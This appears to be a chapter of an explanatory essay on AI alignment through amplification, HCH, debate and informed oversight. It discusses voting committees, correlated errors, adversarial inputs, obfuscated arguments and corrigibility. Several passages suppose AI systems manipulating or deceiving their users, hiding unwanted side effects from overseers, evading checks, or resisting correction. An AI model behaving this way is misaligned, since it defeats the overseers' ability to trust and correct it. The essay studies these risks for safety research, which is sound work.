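In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave a wrong answer in 62% of cases. Requiring approval from at least four of six checkers cut this to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In the other test, an attacker tried to get a secret password from a customer-service model. The model revealed it in 22% of cases without checkers and 3.2% with them.

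Watts and Sokol proved that their method can make failures as rare as desired if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. If it doesn't hold, stricter voting makes failures more common. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong but convincing, and each checker approves of them 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the good answers. If ten checkers all have to approve, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. With 27 checkers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

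Training an agent to win approval can make convincing wrong answers more common. Aksu's result still holds if the check works even on wrong answers the agent found by searching for ones that would pass. A reliable proof checker meets this condition, but Aksu warns that learned reward models often do not.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, adds that checking part of an answer helps less when the answer's quality depends on the whole. A program's syntax can be checked line by line, but whether a word suits a poem may depend on lines the poet hasn't written yet. Under Majumdar's formulas, reliability can fall exponentially with length in both cases, so they don't prove that programs are safer. But the point about checking applies to Hugh's contract, which may be a bad deal even if each clause is acceptable by itself.

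Majumdar also separates tasks where more information would determine the answer from tasks where no amount of information would. The contract may belong to the first group, since Hugh can find out what the clauses mean and decide how much risk his bakery can bear. The choice between the hospital and the malaria nets may belong to the second, because Hugh's verdict depended on which argument he heard first. A committee of his copies would therefore give an answer that only reflected the order in which most of them had heard the arguments.

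## What happens when every copy makes the same mistake?

A committee of Hugh's assistants can outvote a member that fails by chance. But suppose that, in a letter enclosed with its contract, the mill argues convincingly but wrongly that no court would enforce the fee in clause 31. Ten copies of Arthur read the letter, and all of them believe it and vote to sign. The copies know the same things and reason in the same way, so an argument that misleads one will usually mislead the rest.

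Christiano illustrated the difference between isolated and shared failures with copies of himself. On one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and the others could contain it. But if ten copies heard a clever argument for sabotaging the group, all ten would become saboteurs. He uses "attack" to mean any message that makes an agent stop cooperating.

### One failure in ten

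Suppose a single copy fails at a rate of *e*, and a share *c* of its failures come from questions that make every copy fail. Voting can remove most of the other failures, but these remain at a rate of about *c* × *e*, however large the committee. If Hugh again relies on ten committees, each with a different question, he fails at a rate of about 10 × *c* × *e*, which is higher than a single copy's rate when *c* exceeds one tenth.

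The illustrative figures below are calculated assuming a starting failure rate of 1%, committees of three that always outvote a single bad member, a share *c* that stays the same from round to round, and ten questions that fail independently.

| Share of failures common to all copies | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 0.77% | 0.54% | 0.35% |
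| 20% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 14% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 24% | 83% |

Even a 5% share removes most of the benefit of voting, because failures then fall by at most half in each round. Larger committees would help little in the last two rows, where most of the remaining failures are shared.

### How often copies fail together

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of the same model on mathematics, science and general knowledge, using 13 fairly small, openly available models. When the copies answered separately and then voted, going from two copies to thirty raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. A large vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, adding voters only makes the wrong result more certain.

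The researchers estimated that even unlimited voting would beat a single copy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Single copies got at least 17% of the questions wrong on every test, so more than nine tenths of the failures would remain however many copies voted.

Most of these models had to give an answer before explaining it, which probably made their answers less varied. Two models that reasoned first gained 2.8 and 7.2 points from thirty copies, though more than half of their failures remained. The questions were also hard for these models, and chance may cause a larger share of failures in a model that fails only once in a hundred attempts. We therefore can't infer *c* for a very reliable agent from these results, but they give no reason to assume that it would be below one tenth.

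Reasoning can also make the remaining mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, no method that gave more weight to confident answers reliably beat a plain majority vote.

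Different models often share mistakes too, so a committee built from them can still agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone didn't show which one.

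Using different models did help with estimates of quantities, where one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the average of five models from different developers had an error 26% smaller than a typical model's in the group, and also smaller than the best model's. Averaging copies of a single model helped much less, because about 87% of their squared error came from mistakes the copies shared on each question, and averaging more estimates does not reduce that part.

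Shared mistakes also matter when Hugh combines answers to different questions. Suppose ten studies each support the claim that a new agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, together they provide little more evidence than one study. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents researching the safety of their successors would have many hidden links between their errors, because they share weights, training data and methods. They add that existing methods for splitting up hard judgments, including iterated amplification, lack a satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are linked.

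### Questions too simple to mislead anyone

A larger committee can't remove failures that all the copies share, so Christiano proposed changing what each copy sees. In this method, which he calls security amplification, the group splits a question until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. He distinguishes this from reliability amplification, which uses voting.

Suppose we can measure how complex a question is. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that would mislead a single copy, and *k*⁰ the complexity of questions that nobody can split further. If *k*ᴬ is greater than *k*⁰, the group can split any dangerous question into pieces that are each simpler than *k*ᴬ and therefore safe. An attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again, and Christiano hoped to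 repeat this until no attack was simple enough for anyone to find.

He listed five things that this argument needs:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above some basic level splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. an argument that every question below that level is safe;
5. an argument that the group is corrigible as long as every member is, where "corrigible" means disposed to help the overseer stay informed, stay in control and correct mistakes.

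For the first, Christiano suggested meta-execution, in which no copy looks at the whole input. For example, an agent might fail whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy sees only the word "playing" and another only "solitaire". A copy further up learns that the sentence denies that someone is doing something, and can ask what the activity is if it matters. Together the copies can work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. They can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them into producing the phrase. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

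### Measuring complexity

His measure starts from what he would say if someone asked him to pick a question at random. He might use any method that isn't malicious, such as typing random letters or thinking of something that happened to him. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he ends up with question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

Rarer questions are more complex. With logarithms to base 2, a question that would come up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that would come up once in a million has about 20.

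Christiano supposed that half the time he would think of a random question and then pick one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. This makes a subquestion common if it arises in answering many different questions. People might ask when an event happened, for example, because they wonder whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question leads to *N* subquestions, then the probability of a subquestion *Q*′ is at least

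(µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*,

where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to it.

So *Q*′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for less than 1/(2*N*) of the total in the brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. If 100 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, the subquestion is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as any one of them. If only ten do, the formula doesn't guarantee that the subquestion is simpler.

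Hugh's contract shows why this condition is hard to meet. The question "What is half of 24 payments of $1,800?" could come from thousands of contracts and doesn't mention flour. But "Would a court enforce clause 31 against a baker who leaves this mill after a year?" nearly reveals the original question, and a copy may need to read the misleading letter to answer it. Christiano said that his measure couldn't be the right one and that he expected to find something better.

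### A hundred million random questions

To estimate how simple a question must be to be safe, Christiano asked how many random questions one would have to go through before finding an attack. He imagined the overseer as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had heard about every known danger. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. A dedicated team could therefore test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack.

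He would be surprised if such a search succeeded against a careful overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. On his scale, these are about 27 and 100 bits. He gave no reason beyond intuition for either figure, so the 73-bit gap is a fair measure of how little anyone knew about this.

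The estimate also applies to messages that turn up by chance, but an opponent could use a computer model of Hugh to search through far more than 10⁸ messages and send him only the one that works best. Security amplification is supposed to handle this by raising the threshold each round. The group is not yet hard to mislead in the first rounds, however, so those rounds have to take place where nobody is searching for such messages.

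### The impoverished overseer

Splitting questions this finely also loses skills such as translation. Christiano proposed to keep splitting anyway. After enough rounds, an agent that once translated French might not know the language at all and could only recommend looking words up in a dictionary.

Christiano calls the result an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to something like the billion most common questions. A group of such overseers couldn't solve some problems that a single person can. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the group learned to use outside knowledge, for example by deciding when to consult a human translator and how far to trust the translation. That would at least separate the risk of trusting the translator from the problem of training the agent.

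It is an open question whether enough such overseers together can still reason about anything, or whether they get stuck. If they can, a giant table of answers to simple questions, consulted often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought. At 30 seconds per answer, a billion answers would take about 4,000 person-years, which is a large but not absurd project. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will rely on an explicit set of basic reasoning steps that people understand, and a 50% chance it will rely on a messier set learned from humans.

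Even with a better measure of complexity, a copy who never reads the mill's letter can't fall for it, but he also can't notice that it contradicts clause 31. Somebody has to compare the two and decide which to believe. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that some subquestions of a hard judgment will be judgments on which experts disagree. Splitting still helps if each of these is easier than the original, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

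### Arguments that change what Hugh wants

An argument about what is worth wanting is harder to break into parts than a magic phrase, because even if a copy checks each step, someone still has to decide whether the steps together justify a change of mind.

In a discussion titled "Where's the first benign agent?", one participant sketched how people might prove that a group of copies will keep its values. He assumed that almost no ordinary page of text could corrupt a sensible person's values within an hour. If each copy reads one such page, works for an hour and passes on something equally harmless, the whole group should be safe however long it runs.

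A critic raised several problems. Someone with a model of the person and fairly crude search methods might write a page that does corrupt him. A copy might also have a mistaken philosophical insight and pass it on to the others. Averaging over many runs would remove a chance mistake, but not one caused by how the person tends to reason or by the strange environment of living with countless copies of himself. Finally, the group's own output isn't an ordinary page of text, so the first premise may no longer hold if the outside world learns from that output and asks further questions. Someone could then use a series of innocent-looking questions to construct a harmful page.

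The critic concluded that arguing rigorously about whether such a system keeps its values requires a deep understanding of how to judge philosophical arguments. Without it, we can't tell whether a system has learned from a new argument or been corrupted by it. He did not entirely rule out some counterintuitive way around this requirement. But he was pessimistic about gaining that understanding, since written instructions for judging arguments would be vague and a formal method seemed far beyond current knowledge. The participant who had sketched the proof admitted he had no good response.

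Christiano's reply to this kind of worry begins with a test for bad arguments. If Hugh learns that he will hear an argument, judge it correctly and end up believing its conclusion, he might as well accept the conclusion now. So if an argument persuades Hugh, but he wouldn't think it should have after seeing exactly how it persuaded him, he must have judged it incorrectly. Copies of Hugh can apply this test by reading a description of how he evaluated the argument, without hearing the argument. Other copies can then check a description of their evaluation, and so on.

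An argument could be wrong and still pass at every level, and security amplification would then never remove it. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack, since it would have convinced Hugh for reasons he endorses. A critic claimed that well-meaning AI was about as likely to ruin the future by corrupting human values as badly motivated AI was to ruin it in other ways. Christiano asked for a positive argument that the risk was so large.

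His test helps against tricks that depend on excitement, exhaustion or clever wording, but it helps less against a consistent bias. If Hugh gives too much weight to simple principles, every copy will do the same when it reviews the evaluation, and each level of review will approve the one before it. The copies may then agree for reasons Hugh endorses, but the critic would still ask whether he should endorse them.

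Others have proposed cruder protections. One is a set of rules that forbid the copies to answer political questions or run open-ended computer searches for arguments. Another limits the length of messages between copies. According to one account, Christiano thought only messages of about six common words were certain to be safe. A third assigns a second copy to read each copy's notes and remove any copy that shows signs of corruption, which doubles the computation needed.

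Each proposal has an obvious weakness. A group that refuses political questions can't help with political or moral progress. Short messages stop a manifesto from spreading in one piece, but it can still spread in parts if the first message makes its reader ask for the next. A second copy that reads the notes may be persuaded by whatever persuaded the first. A commenter on these proposals expected the most dangerous patterns to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11", because an idea can survive rewording if people naturally restore it after someone garbles it.

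### When HCH chooses to mislead

So far, the copies have gone wrong because something misled them. But HCH, the ideal tree of copies, might mislead its user even if every copy thinks clearly and still has Hugh's values.

A defender of HCH argued that if Hugh wouldn't manipulate us, a system modelled on him wouldn't either. A commenter replied that what a person wouldn't do today is weak evidence of what he would do with a trillion dollars. HCH has Hugh's values but far more resources, so it may discover reasons to act that Hugh never had. In the commenter's deliberately contrived example, a user asks for the capital of France, and HCH knows that the world will be saved if it answers "42" and doomed if it answers anything else. Hugh would answer "42" if he knew this, so HCH would too.

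A more realistic case is a user who asks the wrong question. If HCH can think of another question whose answer would do a thousand times as much good, it may answer that one instead. It might also manipulate the user if honest persuasion would take too long to prevent a disaster. The commenter argued that faithful imitation implies this behavior, since Hugh might do the same if he knew as much.

The defender answered that people only need HCH as an obedient research assistant that answers whatever question it receives, even a poor one. They could then use it to design a better system. But people were supposed to trust HCH because it does what Hugh would do. An assistant that stays on task when Hugh wouldn't is no longer imitating him, so people would need another reason to think it is safe.

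Rejecting answers that stray from the question wouldn't be enough either, because a Hugh who believed that only "42" could save the world would try to hide it in an acceptable answer. The commenter thought some people hoped to avoid the problem by using HCH only at ability levels where it has no strong reason to mislead anyone. He called this hope vague, because one of the first things they would ask for is help building a far more powerful AI, and the answer could have enormous consequences.

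Hugh could choose to be strict about honesty, and his copies would start out with the same commitment. They would have to keep it even when they had reason to believe that one lie would prevent a catastrophe, a situation Hugh never faces in ordinary life. If HCH did deceive its users, they couldn't easily tell whether its training had failed or it was doing what Hugh would have done in its place.

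## Can the whole lose the overseer's intent when every part has it?

Suppose no message misleads the copies, none of them fails by chance, and all of them want what Hugh wants. In 2018 Yudkowsky argued that the group they form could still act against him. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent's good intentions affect only the things it understands.
2. Amplification is useful only if the group can work out things that no single member understands.
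3. When the group acts on something no member understands, nobody in it can tell whether the action helps Hugh or harms him, so their good intentions have no effect on it.
4. A group can therefore harm Hugh even though every member means well.
5. Anyone who relies on amplification needs a further premise about how the members work together.

Yudkowsky did not know what that premise could be. To show that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, he imagined kind, honest people operating a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time by fixed rules. With enough people and time, such a machine could run any program, including a hostile AI. Letting the operators refuse instructions wouldn't help, because someone told to change a 1 to a 0 and move one place left would see no reason to refuse.

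### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English but writes fluent replies to Chinese messages by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Yudkowsky added that if the room orders dinner, the order won't reflect the man's taste. Christiano had described to him a group whose members each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, and none of them sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

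Hugh's flour contract doesn't fit this description. One copy of Arthur may calculate half of 24 payments without knowing why, but the Hugh who asked knows what the figure is for, and the Hugh at the top understands why the fee makes signing a bad idea. The third step of the argument applies only when nobody understands how the pieces fit together, which Yudkowsky expected to happen with problems like inventing Hessian-free optimization.

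Yudkowsky also objected that Hugh's group has no outside measure of its progress, such as the final score of a game. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, a Go program, as a model of amplification. It searches ahead for a better move than its neural network would choose at once, trains the network to choose such moves directly, and repeats. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps this process aimed at winning. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs but never receives the result of a game. Training a second network to skip ahead to the first one's later states would not produce endless improvement, because the system would have only its own estimates of how well it was doing.

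### Avoiding the wrong kind of optimization

Christiano replied that he wasn't arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned"; in his view, a system becomes misaligned only when something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that makes the group more capable without introducing such optimization, and repeat. This could be the premise Yudkowsky asked for. It also explains why Christiano could tolerate imperfect copies of Hugh, since a copy that is merely less intelligent than Hugh makes more mistakes but doesn't work against him.

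Yudkowsky thought a group might become capable by searching for whatever wins the most approval from its members, which would break this premise. If the search produced something much smarter than those members, who each live for only one day, he expected it to manipulate them into approving. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization, and that this would put his scheme back where it started. He saw this as another form of the disagreement about decomposition. His premise fails if a group can solve hard problems only by running a powerful search it doesn't understand.

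### Optimizers that nobody meant to build

Christiano himself described how a careful group could start such a search by accident. Copies pass on instructions and habits as well as answers, and some of these spread better than others. Suppose one note in a thousand ends with a line that makes readers 20% more likely to pass the note on. After 40 handovers, about 60% of the notes will contain that line, even if it doesn't help Hugh. Patterns selected this way might eventually pursue goals of their own and resist correction.

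Christiano thought that applying his methods for reliability and security to groups as well as to single agents would probably solve this, though he lacked good tools for analysing the problem. Voting would have to happen before most copies adopt the harmful habit, because after that a majority vote will preserve it.

Innocent subquestions can also combine into an optimizer. Suppose Hugh wants advice on running his bakery. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and gets a list: higher profits, a steady supply of flour and no debt. It then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" and other copies compare 10,000 plans against the list. The winning plan is to make every loaf 5% lighter than the weight on its label. Hugh would reject this immediately, but nobody thought to put honesty towards customers on the list.

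Although each copy did a sensible piece of work, together they built a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, the outcome approval-direction was supposed to avoid. The more plans the group compares, the more likely it is to find one that exploits the omission, just as an agent that searches through more answers is more likely to find a convincing wrong one.

Christiano concluded that the human operator has to be sensible, but also has to know which kinds of optimization make a system resist correction and avoid asking for them. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already manage this, but he was hopeful mainly because he expected theoretical progress on the question. His reply to Yudkowsky therefore depends on a rule for identifying such optimization that nobody had yet worked out.

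### X and only X

Hugh could inspect each plan before anyone carries it out, which would stop the light loaves. Yudkowsky described a harder case, which he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is often easy to check that something does X, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Suppose an AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and count its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals, and testing its solutions would not reveal that.

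A developer can train an AI to solve cubes by testing whether each cube is solved, but there is no simple test for whether the AI's work contains hidden extras. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years to a careful project. Christiano gave a slightly different account of the cause, in which training rewards the agent only for X but may produce an agent that also pursues some other aim Y and acts to serve both.

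An exact imitation of Hugh would avoid the problem, because it would have exactly his properties. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in amplification, but he thought exact imitation was harder to achieve than superior ability. A program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose play no scholar can tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

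The protection an inexact imitation gives depends on how it differs from the original. A copy of Hugh that differs only in having an IQ five points lower probably won't hide a transmitter in a program. But if the only requirement is that people can't distinguish the copy from Hugh, it may have any aim that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. In an earlier discussion, he had suggested training a million different predictors, so that at least one would be trying only to predict people faithfully, and testing them against real people wherever their predictions differed. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about the versions of this that might be practical. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

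### Seeing what the agent knows

Christiano's main answer to hidden extras was to have a smarter overseer look at how the agent chose an action, as well as the action itself. He called this informed oversight. Amplification is supposed to supply this overseer.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why making the overseer smarter isn't enough on its own. Suppose an agent chooses actions to maximize the reward its overseer gives. From the agent's point of view, this amounts to choosing the best actions by the overseer's standards if the overseer can estimate how well an action meets those standards at least as accurately as the agent can. A smarter overseer may still estimate this less accurately because it lacks something the agent knows. The article calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

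One of Christiano's examples was plagiarism in art. Suppose the agent has to paint an original picture and copies one from an obscure catalogue. The agent knows where the picture came from, but a much smarter overseer who sees only the painting might have to compare it with every picture ever made to detect the copying.

If the overseer could also see the agent's reasoning, it could use everything the agent knows. But *informed oversight* notes that this requires some understanding of how the agent's mind is built. Christiano suggested having the agent share weights with a second model that explains its actions, so that the explainer could draw on what the agent had learned. The overseer would need to understand only the facts the agent knows, not everything the agent does.

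An overseer can have the same data as an agent and still not know everything the agent has learned. For example, an agent that defends a computer network may have learned to recognize attacks from subtle patterns in the traffic that the overseer can miss when reading the same traffic. Christiano thought it was far from obvious how to guarantee that the overseer's explicit procedure captures everything the agent has learned.

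Informed oversight also covers only the actions the overseer examines. An agent may behave well in all of those actions but badly in a situation that hasn't come up. Christiano wanted other methods to find such situations, or to prove that there are none. He considered both problems hard, and said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if he were convinced that either was impossible.

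### One false claim in a thousand

Even complete access to an agent's reasoning won't reveal the flaw in an argument if the agent doesn't know where the flaw is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described this problem in debate, a training method related to amplification. Two AI systems defend different answers before a human judge. The systems break the disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one the judge can settle.

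Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. They stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, a debater might use a vague word and later choose whichever meaning suits him. Under the new rules, his opponent can question a saved copy of him, which doesn't know what was said afterwards. (The human debaters had teammates stand in for the copies.) But Barnes and Christiano found no way to stop what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments invalidated by a few wrong steps, where neither debater knows which steps are wrong.

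A simplified version of their logical example shows how to build one. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement, F. He tosses a coin that nobody looks at, and makes two claims:

- Either F is true or the coin landed heads.
- Either F is true or the coin landed tails.

Together the claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but nobody can say which. The debater can support each claim with another pair, using a new coin each time. A true claim is supported by two true ones, and the false claim by one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

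A judge would be suspicious of the coins, so a real debater uses claims about the subject. He picks a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, would support his answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if his answer is wrong. He then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, either he is defending something true or he has accumulated so many useful false assumptions that he can easily defend a falsehood.

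Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong. A quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim both that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to reliably pick a false one to attack. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would make a debate fail, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why the missing factors are so hard to find. They saw no similar reply to the arguments they built about physics.

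Checking claims at random helps little. For a 90% chance of finding the one false claim among 1,024, Hugh would need to check 922 of them. If he checks a hundred and finds nothing wrong, he can't tell the argument from an honest one, because a long honest argument can also depend on every step. In one of the honest physics arguments, less than half the tree contained around 30 questions. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single answer to side with the honest debater.

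Amplification has the same problem when Hugh's way of splitting a question produces subquestions that the agent can't answer. Barnes pointed out that people can't always tell a bad split with a wrong answer from a good split with a right one unless they unpack the whole tree. This weakens the defence of the flour contract against Yudkowsky's argument. Even if somebody at every level understands how the pieces fit together, one piece that nobody can identify may make the conclusion false.

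Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater can defeat a flawed argument even if nobody finds the flaw. The debaters are Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

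1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true and how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that subclaim, and Bob gives probabilities for the parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses when it isn't.
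5. They repeat this with higher stakes each time, until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Bob can reject the whole argument without finding the false subclaim.

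Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. They also proved that if Alice often answers wrongly, some Bob using a limited multiple of her computation can push her average reward below this minimum. So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as possible to Alice, she will answer almost all questions correctly. If the assumptions fail, the developers will be able to tell from her low average reward.

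The result depends on stability, and a July 2026 revision corrected the earlier definition of it. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a small probability, at most ε, of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

Suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug support it, citing twelve studies, eight of which find that it works. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. If Bob assumes that two of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong while the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all twelve of its steps has a ρ of 12, because Bob can assume that one random step is wrong.

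Training needs far fewer debates when ρ is low. The number needed before the rewards carry a useful signal grows like ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, this is about 1,000 for the drug argument and about 250,000 for the argument that needs every step. In the second case, the method is no more efficient than searching the whole tree.

Using many subclaims may also require much more computation. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, so it grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim. For twelve subclaims, the factor is about 69 billion. This is only an upper bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether anyone can prove a lower limit. But stable arguments usually need several pieces of evidence, which makes this bound large.

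### What the theorem leaves open

Some good arguments are unstable. For example, if the case for signing a forty-page contract depends on none of its clauses being harmful, a mistake about any clause can reverse it. Bob can defeat such an argument even when it is correct and Alice knows the answer to every subclaim. The method is designed to err toward rejecting unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could handle mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

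Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) also presented the method in a shorter post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. People can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but then they also reject honest arguments they can't tell apart from obfuscated ones. She didn't think the new method solved the examples in her original work with Christiano.

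She has a point, but the method still accepts long arguments whose conclusions survive a few errors, and it gives Alice a reason to look for such arguments. It is unknown how many important questions have one.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not how to train him. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, which nobody has for hard questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each change to Alice, but report no experiments.

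In the discussion of the post, Irving said that Bob must also know what Alice knows. If they are similar models and Bob can see her thoughts or the information she works from, she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from him. But if Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that he can't defend against. The method therefore still needs something like informed oversight.

Another commenter asked what happens if human judges consistently overestimate the probability of pleasant-sounding claims. Alice could then choose subclaims that force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself, and she would win either way. Irving agreed that consistent bias could make the full argument unsafe even if the debaters explored every branch. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to judge AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

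## Can each round correct the distortions of the last?

Every method of checking lets some flaws through, so each agent will probably pass some distortion on to the next. Whether the distortion lasts depends on whether the next agent helps Hugh find it or protects it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that the right kind of agent would help Hugh find it, even if the agent's own idea of what Hugh wants is slightly wrong.

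The right kind is a corrigible agent, one that helps Hugh stay informed, stay in control and correct mistakes. It also wants his later AI systems to be corrigible.

### A ravine or a balance beam

Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of Hugh's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and its successors may add more. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share Hugh's preferences, even where it is wrong about what they are. Suppose Arthur wrongly believes that Hugh cares more about cheap flour than about reliable deliveries. Arthur can still know that Hugh would want such a mistake fixed, so it has a reason to ask him before it helps train the next agent.

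Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning a wide range of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. If he is right, designers don't need to give the first agent exactly Hugh's values, only values close enough that the agent wants to be corrected. He compared the usual fear about AI to walking on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He admitted that some small changes to a mind would still cause failure, and that designers have to make those changes unlikely.

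The claim matters for amplification because a group of copies may drift from Hugh's values as it becomes more capable. If it holds, the group will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift destroys its corrigibility. The claim also explains why Christiano could treat agents as simply good or bad when he analysed voting. If agents correct slight distortions, only failures large enough to push them out of the basin need counting. He described the argument as "still not quite right and not at all formal".

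### A rough model of Hugh

For the basin to be broad, an agent that knows Hugh only roughly must still know that he wants to be able to correct it. Christiano thought this was easy to predict. An agent doesn't need to understand Hugh's taste in suppliers to know that he dislikes being lied to, or that he wants a machine to turn off when he presses the off button. Arbital's *Act based agents* gives a more extreme example: even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that a user wouldn't approve of being killed.

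Yudkowsky suggested that predicting the overseer seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so an agent that can invent one should also be able to judge whether a plan is misleading. He also expected predictions of the overseer to improve as agents became smarter, and expected developers to see well in advance whether those predictions were good enough.

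This argument depends on why the agent accepts correction. If an agent has its own long-term values and accepts correction only because it thinks Hugh shares them, even a slight difference between their values gives it a reason to resist him on the points where it needs correcting. An approval-directed agent turns off because Hugh would rate turning off highly, whether or not it shares his view of the future.

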